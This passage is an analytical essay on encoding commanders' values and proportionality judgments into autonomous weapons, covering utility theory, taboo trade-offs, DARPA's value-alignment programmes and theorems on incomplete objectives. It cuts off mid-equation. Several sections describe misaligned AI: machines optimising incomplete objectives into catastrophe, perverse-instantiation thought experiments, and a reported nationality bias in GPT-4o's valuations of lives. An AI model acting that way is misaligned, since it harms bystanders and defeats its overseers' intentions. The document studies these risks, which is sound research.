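The British roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, grants that a computer can solve what he calls the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least harm. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given the harm that remains. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argues that no metric exists for this decision and that it requires an accountable human commander with experience of the situation. The most persuasive form of his argument applies however powerful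 computers become. If nobody can say how many lives a bridge is worth, more computing power will not provide the answer, and some philosophers would add that such values cannot be ranked at all.

The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), do not expect machines to assess military advantage unaided in the near future. But they think people could do part of the work beforehand. For example, a force could set a conservative limit on the collateral damage acceptable when attacking a tank, and adjust it as the battle develops. The machine would then compare its damage estimate with that limit. People, not the machine, would still solve Sharkey's hard problem, but they would do so earlier and for a type of target instead of a particular one.

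Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that the advantage of destroying a target depends on both sides' plans and on how the fighting is going, so a machine would need constant updates. Suppose a bridge is the enemy's only crossing at dawn, and a commander values its destruction at 100 points. She requires a gain of at least 10 points for each expected civilian death, so the machine may attack if it expects no more than ten deaths. By noon the enemy has built a second crossing and the bridge is worth 20 points, so she would accept at most two deaths. A machine still using the dawn value would go ahead with an attack expected to kill six civilians. Sassòli treats such changes as a reason to update machines and develop clearer indicators of proportionality, not as proof that machines can never apply the rule.

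Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, researchers in the Netherlands, have proposed a design in response to the claim that nobody can build distinction, proportionality and precautions into an AI system. The design follows the military targeting cycle, the steps and assessments that commanders complete before assigning force to a target. An earlier position paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describes the targeting system as hypothetical and its framework as a hybrid, with some parts driven by data and others by explicit knowledge.

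*Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* explains that proportionality centres on comparing two values, the anticipated military advantage and the expected incidental harm. The comparison is used to rule out attacks, so it works like a hard limit that rises with the importance of the target. According to the Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL*, Zurek and other colleagues have also developed a weighting model of the same comparison for software that advises human commanders.

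A simplified rule, which is not taken from these papers, shows where people have to supply values. The machine may attack only if

H ≤ k × A

Here A is the military advantage, H is the expected harm, and k is the ratio above which harm counts as excessive. Someone has to decide what each target is worth, how to add different kinds of harm together, and where to set k. Suppose a gun position is worth 60 points and k is 0.5, so that the machine may accept up to 30 points of harm. The attack is expected to cause half a civilian death, at 40 points per death, and 5 points of damage to houses. That comes to 25 points, and the machine may attack. Any one of three changes would reverse the result:

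| Change to the values | Harm | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 30 | Allowed |
| The likely victim is a child, and a child's death counts double | 45 | 30 | Forbidden |
| Psychological harm counts, at 8 points | 33 | 30 | Forbidden |
| k is 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 25 | 24 | Forbidden |

Lawyers disagree about these choices. Provost and Wijenayake (2024), in *Collateral kids*, argue that the law requires harm to a child to count for more than harm to an adult. Gillard sees no reason in principle to leave out mental harm, though she finds it hard to identify and quantify at present. Maathuis (2026) simulates proportionality assessments with rules drawn from experts. She runs all 54 combinations in her set of scenarios and compares a version that counts only physical injury with one that adds psychological injury. Such a simulation can show how much the assessments depend on including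 psychological injury, but someone still has to decide whether to include it.

These models answer Sharkey's objection on one reading, because a machine can carry out a proportionality assessment once people have supplied the values, but not on the other, because neither the law nor the models supply those values. How serious this is depends on how much disagreement the law allows. Courts generally ask what a reasonable commander could have concluded from the information available, and reasonable commanders differ. A model with slightly wrong values might therefore be as lawful as they are if its verdicts stay within the range of theirs, whereas it would often break the law if every attack had one correct answer. Researchers could test whether its verdicts stay within that range by giving the same cases to the model and to a panel of commanders and military lawyers.

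A model could pass that test and still change how people think. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) warns that numbers often overshadow humanitarian concerns in targeting, and that the speed and scale of AI systems may make this worse and strengthen an "illusion of precision warfare". An officer who sees a harm score of 25 against a limit of 30 may stop asking about the people in the building. INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, argues nearly the opposite, that legal and ethical constraints are more effective inside a model's objectives and thresholds than in occasional outside reviews. Both could be right, since a built-in limit may prevent the worst strikes while discouraging thought about those just below it.

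The ICRC, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, objects on different grounds. It holds that human beings must decide whether harm would be excessive, because the law binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. By this standard, even a model whose judgements always matched those of good commanders could only advise them. A commander who sets values beforehand might reply that she is one of the people who plan the attack. This is plausible for a gun that defends one harbour for one night, since she knows the approaches, the likely weapons and where the wreckage would fall. It is much less plausible for a machine that will search a province for a month, because she cannot weigh the concrete advantage of destroying a target that nobody has found yet.

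## Whether commanders' values can be measured precisely and consistently

A commander defending a harbour for one night may know exactly what she wants to protect but be unable to assign it a numerical value. This may be because her staff are asking her the wrong questions, or because her values lack the structure that a utility function requires. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out that structure in the 1940s.

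### The four conditions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a person who chooses between gambles, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. In the usual modern version of their theorem, her preferences must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two options. If her engineers can either restore power to a hospital or clear a mined road, she prefers one of these or ranks them equally.
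- Transitivity: if she would rather destroy a radar station than a fuel depot, and a fuel depot than a bridge, she would rather destroy the radar station than the bridge.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. If she ranks sinking a carrier above calling off the attack, and calling it off above losing a fighter for nothing, then at some chance of success the attack is exactly as good as calling it off.
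- Independence: adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two options does not change their order. If she prefers a dawn attack to a night attack, she still prefers it when a storm has a 30 percent chance of cancelling either one.

If a commander's preferences meet all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), there is a utility function that gives option A a higher expected utility than option B exactly when she prefers A to B.

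Real people break these conditions. A commander who will not accept any chance of hitting a hospital, however small, breaks continuity, so an ordinary utility function cannot represent her limit. People also break independence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that many people choose a sure gain over an 80 percent chance of a gain one-third larger, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger gain to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. A commander with the same tendency would rescue 30 soldiers for certain rather than take an 80 percent chance of rescuing 40. If both probabilities were cut to a quarter, she would switch to the plan that might rescue 40, and no utility function can produce both choices.

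A commander who gives conflicting answers might revise one of them once somebody points out the conflict. Completeness is the more doubtful condition, because a commander who cannot rank two options may have no mistake to correct.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A commander with one company of engineers might have to choose between sending it to a hospital and sending it to a road. If she knows the relevant facts but cannot say that either choice is better, her staff might record this as indifference and give both options the same score.

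The small-improvement test checks whether they are right. The staff offer her a slightly better version of the hospital option, in which the engineers also restore power to one nearby street. If the hospital and the road had been equally good, this addition would make her choose the hospital. If she still cannot choose, the original options were not equal, although neither was better. Giving them equal scores would mean scoring the improved hospital option above the road, which would imply a preference she does not have.

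Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Ruth Chang thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think "better" is vague, or that one option is better but the person cannot tell which. The commander's answers do not determine a number on any of these views.

DeWees and colleagues acknowledge that commanders may be "torn" even with perfect information, for example when they know a mission will succeed but the pilot will die. But a torn commander has no strong preference, so she would pass their carrier test with many different sets of numbers.

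Gaps in her preferences can also do harm over a series of choices. Suppose she has already ordered the improved hospital option. A staff officer suggests the road, and since she ranks neither higher, she agrees. Another suggests the original hospital plan, and she agrees for the same reason. She now has a plan she considers worse than her first. A machine could avoid this by keeping a record of the options it had turned down and never accepting anything worse than one of them. This is easy to program, but it requires more than giving each outcome a number.

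### Asking for the numbers

Decision analysts have several ways to find out a person's trade-offs. The simplest is the exchange question, a series of paired choices like those in the carrier test.

Another method uses gambles. The commander can call off an attack or order one that will either sink the carrier without loss or lose both fighters and leave the carrier afloat. Her staff ask how likely success would have to be before she was indifferent. With 1,000 points for the carrier and −500 for each fighter, the answer should be 50 percent:

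0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 0

If she insists on a 70 percent chance, the loss of both fighters must count for about 2,333 points, or 1,167 each. Her answer to the exchange question implied 500 each. She may dislike risk, or find the certainty of bringing everyone home especially attractive. Her staff have to decide which answer reflects her values.

To set swing weights, the commander imagines an operation in which everything has gone as badly as it could and says what she would most like to put right. Suppose she values sinking the carrier and saving both her fighters equally. If the carrier is worth 1,000 points, each fighter is worth 500. If the operation puts twenty fighters at risk and she values saving all of them as much as sinking the carrier, each fighter is worth only 50. People tend to adjust their weights too little when the amounts at stake change, which decision analysts call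 a range effect. Asking a commander how "important" her fighters are can lead to the same error, because the question leaves out how many she might lose.

A commander's answers to the same kind of question can also conflict. She might, for example, be willing to give up two fighters to sink one carrier, and one fighter to sink three enemy patrol boats. Those answers make a carrier worth six patrol boats, but when her staff ask her directly, she says ten. If the carrier is worth 1,000 points, a patrol boat is worth about 167 points by her first two answers and 100 by her third. Given a choice between sinking one carrier and sinking eight patrol boats, the machine would choose the boats at 167 points each (1,333 against 1,000) and the carrier at 100 (800 against 1,000).

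The usual remedy is to show her the conflict and let her reconsider. Software could also spread the disagreement evenly over her three answers, replacing them with consistent numbers, none of which she gave. A carrier would then be worth about 2.4 fighters, a fighter about 3.6 patrol boats, and a carrier about 8.4 patrol boats.

Asking a commander more questions than necessary at least reveals inconsistencies between the answers. With ten attributes, nine exchanges between pairs are enough to fix all the weights, but those nine answers alone cannot show whether the commander is consistent. There are 45 possible pairs, so the other 36 can serve as checks.

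### What adding the scores assumes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions guarantee that a utility function exists, but writing it as a sum of separate scores for carriers and fighters requires further assumptions.

A utility function that gives every fighter the same value can misrepresent a commander's judgement. Suppose a commander has four fighters to protect a convoy, and she would deduct 300 points for losing the first, 400 for the second, 600 for the third and 1,200 for the last. The deduction for losing one fighter for certain is then 300 points, while the expected deduction for a 25 percent chance of losing all four is 625 (0.25 × 2,500). The average loss is one fighter in both cases, so a function that deducted 500 points for every fighter would treat them as equal. To capture the difference, her staff would need four numbers instead of one, and different numbers again for a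 squadron of sixty.

Adding also assumes that the value of one attribute does not depend on what happens to the others. A test for this uses two plans, each of which comes down to the toss of a coin:

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carrier sunk, both fighters lost | Carrier survives, no fighters lost | 0 |
| B | Carrier sunk, no fighters lost | Carrier survives, both fighters lost | 0 |

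Each plan has an even chance of sinking the carrier and an even chance of losing both fighters. Any function that scores carriers and fighters separately and adds the results will rank the plans equally, whatever its weights. But a commander may well prefer plan A because its crews die only if the carrier is sunk. Her staff could represent this preference with an extra penalty for losing fighters while the carrier survives, but only if they thought to ask her about it.

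### How much precision a choice needs

Some decisions hardly depend on the exact numbers. In the earlier illustration, a close attack has a 0.9 chance of sinking the carrier and loses 0.6 fighters on average, while a distant attack has a 0.6 chance and loses 0.1. The scores change with the value of a fighter as follows:

| Points for losing a fighter | Close attack | Distant attack |
|---|---|---|
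| −400 | 660 | 560 |
| −500 | 600 | 550 |
| −600 | 540 | 540 |
| −700 | 480 | 530 |

As before, the machine switches to the distant attack when a lost fighter scores worse than −600.

A commander's answers may not be precise enough to show whether she values a fighter above or below the threshold. If she would give up one fighter, but not two, to sink a second carrier, a fighter is worth between 500 and 1,000 points. To learn whether it is worth more than 600, her staff could ask whether she would give up five fighters to sink three carriers, but few people have a firm opinion about that. The gamble and exchange questions gave values of 1,167 and 500 points. With one value, the system would send the fighters in close, and with the other it would keep them at a distance.

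A mistake near the threshold loses little value in a single choice. If the commander's real figure is 650 and the machine uses 500, it chooses an attack worth 510 points to her over one worth 535, a loss of 25 points. If her real figure is 1,000, the loss is 200 points. The loss can also grow when a machine searches many options, because it may find some that look good only because of the error.

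A commander who is torn can give a range instead of a number. If she can say only that a fighter is worth between 400 and 700 points, the machine can score each option at both ends and rank one above another only if it scores higher across the whole range. Here both attacks beat calling off the mission, which scores zero, but neither attack beats the other across the whole range. She could choose between them if there were time. If there isn't, the machine needs a rule for breaking the tie, such as taking the option with fewer losses, and choosing that rule is a value judgement somebody has to make beforehand.

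### Questions that people dislike answering

Commanders might find it easier to weigh aircraft against ships than lives against money. DeWees and colleagues want them to weigh military objectives against both "dollars and lives". Psychologists call it a taboo trade-off to give up something people regard as sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. They call a trade-off between two sacred things, such as one person's life and another's, tragic rather than taboo.

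Because of taboos, a person's answers about some trade-offs may not predict their answers about others. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) adapts a thought experiment about a government that spends two million euros to save a life and would torture a suspected terrorist to save one. If two million is the most it would spend, consistency seems to require that it also torture the suspect to prevent two million euros' worth of property damage. Most people would reject that conclusion. An analyst who inferred the value of every outcome from a few trade-offs could therefore program a machine to make others that its commander would find abhorrent.

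The description of a trade-off can affect people's answers as much as its terms do. Chorus and colleagues recount a survey, reported by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, about a government that spends 100 million dollars less on cleaning up a waste site, so that the clean-up saves 200 lives instead of 400. Between 35 and 72 percent of respondents agreed with the policy, depending on how it was described. Support rose, for instance, when respondents were told that the government had concluded the policy was morally right. In every version, the government saved 500,000 dollars for each additional life it failed to save. Staff officers who write a commander's questions could influence her answers in the same way, by choosing whether to describe a target as an artillery battery or as the guns that are shelling a city.

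Chorus and colleagues ran their own experiment with 99 Dutch car commuters. Each commuter accepted or rejected 16 versions of a national road scheme, which gave the researchers 1,584 choices. A scheme could raise or lower four things: a yearly car tax by 300 euros, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. In nine versions, lower tax or shorter journeys came with more injuries or deaths. The researchers compared an ordinary weighted sum with one that included a penalty for any such exchange:

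V = Σ βₘxₘ + τ × I

Here xₘ is the change in an attribute, βₘ is its weight, and I is 1 if the scheme involves at least one taboo trade-off and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ was estimated at −0.44, almost as large as the effect of 20 more minutes of travel a day. In the simplest model the evidence for the penalty was weak, because it was statistically significant only if the researchers assumed beforehand that it would be negative. Models that allowed for differences between people fitted better and gave clearer evidence of the penalty. Despite the penalty, 29 percent of the commuters supported a scheme that cut tax and travel time but increased injuries and deaths.

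The choice of model can also change the estimated value of a life. In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) asked 708 people in the Netherlands to choose between health insurance policies that differed in monthly premium and in the number of patients who would die. With an ordinary weighted sum, respondents seemed willing to pay 1.98 euros a month to save 1,000 lives. With separate penalties for taboo trade-offs, the estimate fell to 0.57 euros, because the weight on deaths no longer included people's dislike of the exchange itself. The first estimate was about 3.5 times the second, although both used the same answers. A difference of that size would move a fighter from 200 points to 700. In a second experiment, about organ transplants, the answers of 691 people showed no significant penalty for taboo trade-offs overall.

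These results come from commuters and insurance customers, and commanders may be more used to such choices. Chorus and colleagues suggest testing whether people show a different aversion when they answer as policymakers, a role closer to a commander's, instead of as citizens. They present their model as a description of how people choose and don't claim that people ought to choose this way. Whoever builds the machine would have to decide whether a commander's reluctance is part of her values or a distortion to remove. If it is part of her values, a simple weighted sum will leave it out, because the penalty applies to trading deaths against money and not to either one separately.

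### Measuring military medics

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried to measure the values of military personnel more directly. DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment to quantify how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers in situations with no agreed right answer. Its manager, Matt Turek, said that conventional tests of AI require people to agree on the right answer beforehand. The programme began with medical triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. DARPA (2023) planned to start with small units in austere conditions and then move to mass-casualty events.

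The researchers describe each decision-maker by a few attributes, which here are tendencies in a person, such as risk aversion, rather than features of an outcome. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios built around attributes drawn from earlier studies and interviews with triage experts. Each scenario tests one attribute by offering answers that reflect a high or low level of it. *ALIGN* (2025) shows how setting the level of an attribute can change a language model's decision. In its example, a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. By default, the model treats the thief first. When told to give great weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first because of that person's greater "moral merit".

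Kitware, a contractor on the programme, explains in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that language models score the options against the chosen attributes, and a statistical model then turns the scores into a recommendation. Scoring and choosing are therefore separate steps, much as they are in a system with a utility function.

The main results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured how much each participant favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation and members of their own unit, protected themselves, and looked for more casualties instead of staying with those they had. Participants then saw decisions by a baseline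 system and by AI systems that matched their attributes well or badly, and rated how much they trusted each system.

People trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation was clearer, since participants who were willing to delegate chose the matched system 85 percent of the time when they had to choose between it and the baseline. The attribute scores also predicted participants' behaviour in a more realistic triage exercise in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated patients, which suggests that the questions measured more than how people answer questionnaires.

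Scores on these attributes do not yet measure a commander's trade-offs. A high score for favouring one's own unit, for example, does not show how many strangers a medic would leave untreated to save one comrade. Testing the same medics again some weeks later would show how stable the scores are. The trust ratings also do not measure whether the decisions were right. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment, so an AI that faithfully copied a medic's loyalty to his unit could break the law, in which case measuring that loyalty more accurately would make the AI's decisions worse.

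DARPA has since moved the work to cyber defence, where systems have to balance keeping data secret, accurate and available. According to Kitware, the agency wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate to the AI from 60 to 85 percent. This target differs from the 85 percent in the triage trial, which compared two AI systems. On its *In the Moment* page, DARPA now describes the programme's question as whether matching a "super intelligence" to individual people affects their willingness to delegate in high-stakes work.

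DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) starts with the task rather than the person. DARPA set it up to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out, but not to build such systems. Its researchers also face Turek's problem, because a benchmark needs a standard of good performance and experts disagree about the hard cases.

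### Trade-offs that nobody entered

Language models may have trade-offs of their own, which matters if they score a commander's options or fill gaps in her instructions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives in a particular country. It fitted a curve on which utility rises with the logarithm of the number, so that each further life adds less, and calculated how many units of one thing a model would exchange for another. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, valued lives in the United States significantly below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

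Critics object that such tests force the model to choose. Its answers may change with the wording, the order of the options, or whether it can call two outcomes equally good, so the resulting exchange rate may reflect the questions more than any settled value in the model. Forced choices raise a similar doubt about people, since a commander who is torn will also name one option if her staff insist. Still, a model that has to choose during a mission will not be able to call two lives equal, and even an unstable bias could then determine whom it protects. Developers could check for such a bias by changing only the nationality of the people in a scenario and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

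### When commanders disagree

Officers would still want different things even if their values could be measured perfectly. Smeele and colleagues found that their insurance respondents fell into three groups, which would pay 2.98, 0.43 and 0.17 euros a month to save 1,000 lives. An average would describe none of these groups well. In the Moment avoids averaging by matching the AI to a particular person or group, which suits an AI that advises one medic. This approach is less suitable for a weapon that stays in service when a new commander takes over, or for two ships that defend the same convoy using utility functions with different weights.

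Voting may not produce a usable ranking either. Suppose three officers must decide how to deal with an enemy command post in a town. They can use a missile, send in a raiding party or hold fire.

| Officer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missile | Raid | Hold fire |
| B | Raid | Hold fire | Missile |
| C | Hold fire | Missile | Raid |

Two of the three officers prefer the missile to the raid, two prefer the raid to holding fire, and two prefer holding fire to the missile. Each officer's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are not transitive, so no utility function can represent them. The officers could add up their scores instead, but under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, and an officer who scored everything in thousands would outweigh one who used tens. Aliman and Kester deal with this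 by giving each person the same total weight to distribute. This is a reasonable convention, but the officers' preferences don't require it.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find some disagreements before a system goes into use. The method turns the values of the people concerned into rules, and software checks whether the rules can conflict. In the paper's medical example, a patient limits consent to monitoring while the system is already tracking the patient outdoors. One rule requires the tracking to continue and another forbids it. The software identifies the conflict, and people then have to negotiate which rule takes priority. The method distinguishes fixed requirements, such as safety, from values that people may trade off in context, so it is closer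 to a goal function with red lines than to weights alone.

One person's judgements can conflict in the same way. A commander might think she should choose the missile over the raid because it spares her soldiers, the raid over holding fire because the mission matters, and holding fire over the missile because the missile would kill civilians. Each judgement is plausible, but no single ranking of the options satisfies all three.

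Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues from impossibility results in ethics that machines making high-stakes decisions about lives should not pursue a utility function in the strict sense. Ethicists have proved that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy a certain set of principles, each of which seems hard to give up. The best-known difficulty comes from comparing 10 billion people who have very good lives with 10,000 billion whose lives are barely worth living. If a very good life is worth 80 points and one barely worth living is worth 1, the larger population has the higher total, 10,000 billion points against 800 billion. Most people find it repugnant to prefer the larger population, but rankings that avoid this conclusion violate some other principle in the set.

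He prefers machines that are uncertain about their objectives. Such a machine might use a partial ranking, which leaves some options unranked, or assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Uncertainty does not remove the conflict. Every complete ranking of the missile, the raid and holding fire breaks at least one of the commander's three judgements. If the machine assigns probabilities to several rankings, the probabilities of breaking each judgement therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be a third or more. With n judgements that form a circle like this, at least one must be 1/n or more.

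Like the small-improvement test, Eckersley's argument depends on the difference between rating two options as equal and being unable to rank them. A machine that rates them as equal can pick either at random, but one that can't rank them has a reason to ask for help.

Aliman and Kester agree that functions affected by the impossibility theorems are a safety risk, but they think the theorems apply only to functions that leave out the people who do the judging. In their example, people today would be appalled by a policy that led to the enormous, barely contented population. But if that population already existed, its members might be appalled by a policy that led to the small, happy one, since most of them would have to die out or be killed. A function can account for both reactions if it scores the whole transition and includes the mental state of the people judging it. Aliman and Kester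 also suggest letting people experience possible futures in virtual reality before scoring them, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel.

The reply is convincing about populations, where the starting point clearly matters. But if the same outcome counts as a different option whenever the starting point or the judge's state of mind changes, almost any set of preferences becomes consistent, and consistency is no longer much of a check on the numbers. The reply also does not help the commander outside the town. Her three judgements concern the same situation at the same moment, and they still conflict after she has put herself into the function. She has to give up one of them or accept a machine that sometimes cannot determine what she would want.

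Few missions involve a choice between future populations, so the theorems have little bearing on a battery that defends a harbour. Conflicts among three or four sensible principles are much more likely. Eckersley's remedy works for these conflicts as long as the machine can refer the choice to a person. When a missile is seconds away, there is no time for that, and a machine that can't resolve the conflict will follow a default that its designers or commander chose beforehand.

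## What happens when the encoded values differ from the intended ones

A machine's encoded values are the trade-offs written into it. The commander's intended values are the trade-offs she would endorse, on reflection, in the situation that arises. The two can differ even after she has resolved every conflict in her answers, and the machine can then calculate without error and still carry out a plan that appals her.

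Aliman and Kester, who designed their framework to prevent perverse instantiation, collect several extreme cases of it. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. In another, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a machine told to make everyone happy kills everyone so that nobody is left to be unhappy. Aliman and Kester attribute such cases to two errors. The designers may have chosen a poor measure, such as smiles instead of well-being. They may also have ignored how people today feel about the way the machine reaches its goal. Even with a good measure of well-being, a machine could meet its goal through a secret genocide that left a few contented survivors.

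An uncrewed convoy whose utility function has only a few attributes can go wrong for much the same reasons as these imaginary machines, even though the machines are far more powerful than any weapon.

### A missing attribute, a wrong weight and an outdated value

Suppose an uncrewed armoured convoy has to reach a besieged garrison. Route P goes around a town, scores 560 points and endangers nobody. Route Q goes through the town, where the convoy would have to fight past enemy positions. It is ten minutes faster and each minute saved is worth 2 points, so it scores 580, but the fighting would kill 30 bystanders on average. The utility function counts time and lost vehicles but not bystanders, so the machine takes route Q.

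Adding bystanders to the utility function protects them only if their deaths carry enough weight. Before deaths are counted, route Q scores 20 points higher than route P, but it would kill 30 people. The machine therefore switches to route P only if each death subtracts more than 20/30, or about 0.67, points. At half a point per death, route Q still scores higher, at 565 to 560.

If the commander believes that a death should count for 50 points, route Q is worth −920 to her (580 − 30 × 50). Choosing it over route P loses 1,480 points by her values, but a machine that omits deaths records a gain of 20. If the machine did count deaths, it would still choose correctly with a weight almost 75 times too low. Elicitation errors as large as those in the Dutch insurance experiment, where two models of the same answers differed by a factor of 3.5, would therefore not change the choice here. Such errors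 matter when the options are close in value. A missing attribute is usually a worse fault than a wrong weight, because its weight is exactly zero and setting the other weights carefully cannot make up for it.

A value that was right when the commander set it can also be wrong by the time the machine uses it. Suppose that route R is an hour faster than route P but loses two more vehicles on average, at 50 points each. If each minute saved is worth 2 points, route R scores 580 (560 + 120 − 100) against route P's 560, and the commander would also choose it while the garrison is running out of ammunition. Then an airdrop resupplies the garrison overnight. A minute is now worth only 0.2 points to her, so the hour saved is worth 12 points and route R is 88 points worse than route P. The machine still takes route R, although nobody forgot an attribute and every weight was correct the evening before.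 The regular updates that Aliman and Kester propose may be frequent enough to track a society's view of civilian deaths, but they may be too slow for the value of an hour to a garrison, which can change in one night.

A system that matches the commander's values perfectly may still be misaligned. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. Those humans surely include the people in the town, so by this standard a machine that faithfully copied a callous commander's values would be misaligned.

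### Why a wider search finds more bad routes

A machine that compares two routes needs some bad luck to find a deadly shortcut among them. A machine that compares a thousand will probably find one. Suppose that 1 route in 200 passes through an inhabited place that the function ignores, and that every such route scores more than the best harmless one. The machine then picks a deadly route whenever its list of n routes contains at least one, which has a probability of

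1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Routes compared | Chance of picking a deadly route |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 percent |
| 10 | 5 percent |
| 100 | 39 percent |
| 1,000 | 99 percent |

The example assumes that deadly routes score best. This is often realistic, because going around people takes time and fuel, and the utility function penalizes both. If harmless routes could score just as high, a wider search would also find better harmless routes, and the risk would grow more slowly.

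Small random errors cause a related problem, because a machine that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose that several plans are equally good, but each score is either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chances. With only one plan, the average error is zero. If the machine picks the higher-scoring of two plans, the score of its choice is too high by 5 points on average. With ten plans, the average error is almost 10 points.

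The wide search that DeWees and colleagues want from machines is an advantage when the utility function is right, but it makes an omission more dangerous.

### The theorem on incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as it can go. They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the machine can always trade a little more of it for an attribute the objective includes.

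The lowest possible value might still be tolerable. The theorem gives two conditions under which the result is as bad as one cares to imagine:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is closed and bounded. Here s lists the amounts of all the attributes, U(s) is the person's true utility, and C(s) ≤ 0 means that the available resources allow s.
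- At least one attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough.

Complete optimisation of the incomplete objective then brings true utility down to or below any given level, however low, if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the person included and whatever method the machine uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the first condition the result does not hold for at least one incomplete objective.

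They illustrate the model with a system that recommends articles. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they ask the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. With invented starting values, one possible course looks like this:

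| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective works well for a while. Anyone who tested the system midway would find that true utility had risen from 16 to 20, although diversity and well-being had each fallen from 7 to 5. They might see no reason to stop the system.

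The theorem has limits when applied to weapons. It assumes that the machine optimises without end, whereas a convoy stops when it reaches the garrison. It also requires the neglected attribute to be able to fall far. A function that ignores bystanders can do enormous harm in a city, but little in open water where the only vessel in range is the target. Finally, the theorem covers functions that omit attributes, not those that include every attribute but weight them poorly.

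Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem through information. They ask how much an objective that scores only outcomes must convey about the designer's values before a highly capable machine can safely maximise it. Their lower bound, in bits, is

I ≥ (1/p) × D(v, q)

Here p is a capable machine's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The safety threshold is v, and q is roughly the value that results from maximising an objective unrelated to the designer's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is 0.001, D is 2.33 bits and the objective needs at least D/p, or 2,330 bits. Twenty weights stored as 32-bit numbers contain at most 640 bits.

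The bound divides by p because any safe outcome the designer describes may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify many alternatives. But the bound assumes that knowing one outcome's value doesn't help predict another's. A weighted sum assumes the opposite, for example that 31 deaths are slightly worse than 30. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a case where outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the amount of information needed could still be impractically large. Their result is most worrying for a machine that can bring about outcomes unlike any its designers had in mind. Under their conditions, serious harm requires competence, so a machine that acts at random is safe.

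### The crash rates that published functions would accept

Research on self-driving cars provides evidence of how well specialists write such functions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers about software that learns to drive by collecting rewards. The rewards over a whole drive are added into a score, so they amount to a utility function. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers closely and could test the functions in nine.

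In the first comparison, seven of the nine functions tested gave a higher score to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes than to one that stays parked.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. If p is the probability of a successful trip at that indifference point, it satisfies

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

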